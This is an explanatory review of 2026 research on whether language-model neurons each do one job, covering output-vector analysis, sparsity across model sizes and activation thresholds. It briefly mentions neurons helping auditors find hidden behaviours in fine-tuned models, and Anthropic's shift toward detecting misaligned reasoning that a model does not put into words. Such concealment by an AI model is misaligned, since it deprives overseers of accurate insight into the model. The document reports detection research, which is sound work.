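In a study published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined neurons through their outputs. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

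Looking at a neuron's outputs can reveal a common function that looking at its inputs misses. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at these inputs would probably call it polysemantic, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John", so its output has one meaning. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

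Overall, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If "at once" meant that the input contained two features that share the neuron, superposition would also predict a low rate, because a neuron can represent many features across a dataset even if those features are rare and seldom occur together.

The finding is more informative than that because each neuron's output vector is fixed. If several unrelated features shared a neuron, its vector would normally have to contribute to all of their outputs. Each time the neuron fired, it would add a little of each output, and other active neurons would strengthen the right one. An audit that considered everything in the vector should notice this mixture even when only one feature was present, but an audit that looked only for concepts relevant to the current text could miss it. The 1% result is therefore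 strong evidence against shared neurons if the audit considered the whole vector, and weak evidence if it looked only for relevant concepts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. This addresses the worry that each layer uses its own representation, but it is not direct evidence about how many features share a neuron.

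### Single neurons against combinations

Even clean neurons may not be the best units for every purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

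The advantage of trained classifiers suggests that some information about harmful text lies in combinations of neurons, but this does not require superposition. "Harmful text" covers many topics, including weapons, fraud and threats, so a classifier may do better simply because it can combine many neurons that each respond to a single feature.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. The gap in completeness is partly expected, since principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variance, but the gap in interpretability is more surprising. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, is an old architecture whose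 neurons may be unusually messy.

In November 2025, however, the research organisation Transluce found that circuits made of neurons in language models could be as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, and match the model's behaviour as well. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs as the baseline instead of its neurons. This was a poor test of whether neurons are good units of analysis, because those outputs go into the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning.

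### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%, the same limit as in the Goodfire result.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many per token.

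| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers do not show whether any neuron is polysemantic. The fourth-power network would produce a share close to 21%, and all its neurons are polysemantic. Each of its inputs is present 2% of the time, so a neuron that serves twelve of them is strongly active on about 22% of examples. A network with one feature per neuron could have the same share if its features were much more common.

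The rising count makes clean neurons less useful, because explaining a prediction to which 286,000 neurons contribute takes more than a label for each one. Rare mixtures could also add up. If 1% of those neurons each added two unrelated concepts, every token would have nearly 3,000 mixed contributions.

inneratom-ai also recalculated the sparsity of Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left another expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that one too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons compete on equal terms, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss limit.

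The router can also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that would respond to both cats and cars will seem to respond only to cats if its expert receives only tokens about cats. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router did, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

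Model size also complicates the comparison with older studies. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, while Bricken and colleagues' model had 512. If neurons in modern models look less polysemantic, the reason could be better tools, better architecture or more neurons. The superposition hypothesis would predict that having more neurons has this effect. Applying the new methods to the old one-layer model would help separate the effect of better tools from the effects of architecture and size.

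### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

The threshold can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a million tokens the Titanic neuron responds to the Titanic 10 times with strength 10, to other voyages 100 times with strength 3, and to steam engines 200 times with strength 2. Every activation above a threshold of 5 is about the Titanic. Without a threshold, the Titanic accounts for only an eighth of the total activity, or 37% if activations are squared first. All three are reasonable ways to measure what a neuron mainly responds to.

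The ablation results partly justify a high threshold, because removing weak activations did little damage. But it did some damage, and the measurement is an average over all text, so a weak activation could still matter a great deal in the few texts where the model's output depends on it. Cammarata also prefers not to use one threshold for every neuron, since neurons have different natural ranges. That may suit individual neurons better, but it gives researchers more freedom to choose a threshold that makes a neuron look monosemantic.

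Judging whether two meanings are related is a bigger problem. "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending, and Colorado has tornadoes, so a judge could call that neuron's modes related for at least two reasons. The judge might also find connections between many pairs of meanings taken from different neurons, and a figure such as 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how often. Cammarata does not want readers to put much weight on the exact number and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

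testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used. Researchers want interpretability most when a model does something new or harmful, so success on ordinary text may not be enough. The post proposes testing neurons on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, as well as gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and tokens known to cause strange behaviour. It also suggests a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. This matters for superposition too, because unusual text may bring together features that could share a neuron safely during training only because they rarely met.

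### Reactions

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that neural networks are understandable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata is arguing against conclusions from his own earlier papers, and Shone and Dunlap's work gives the claim some support from outside Goodfire, although they measured something different.

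Other researchers were more sceptical about what the essay means for the field than about particular neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

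Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher could correctly label most neurons and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and says some readers have taken the claims too far. Linsefors, whose doubts about superposition in MLPs come mostly from noise and the need for compression, reached a similar conclusion about neurons in a different way.

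Anthropic's interpretability team, which published much of the research on superposition, has changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but has moved over the past year towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.
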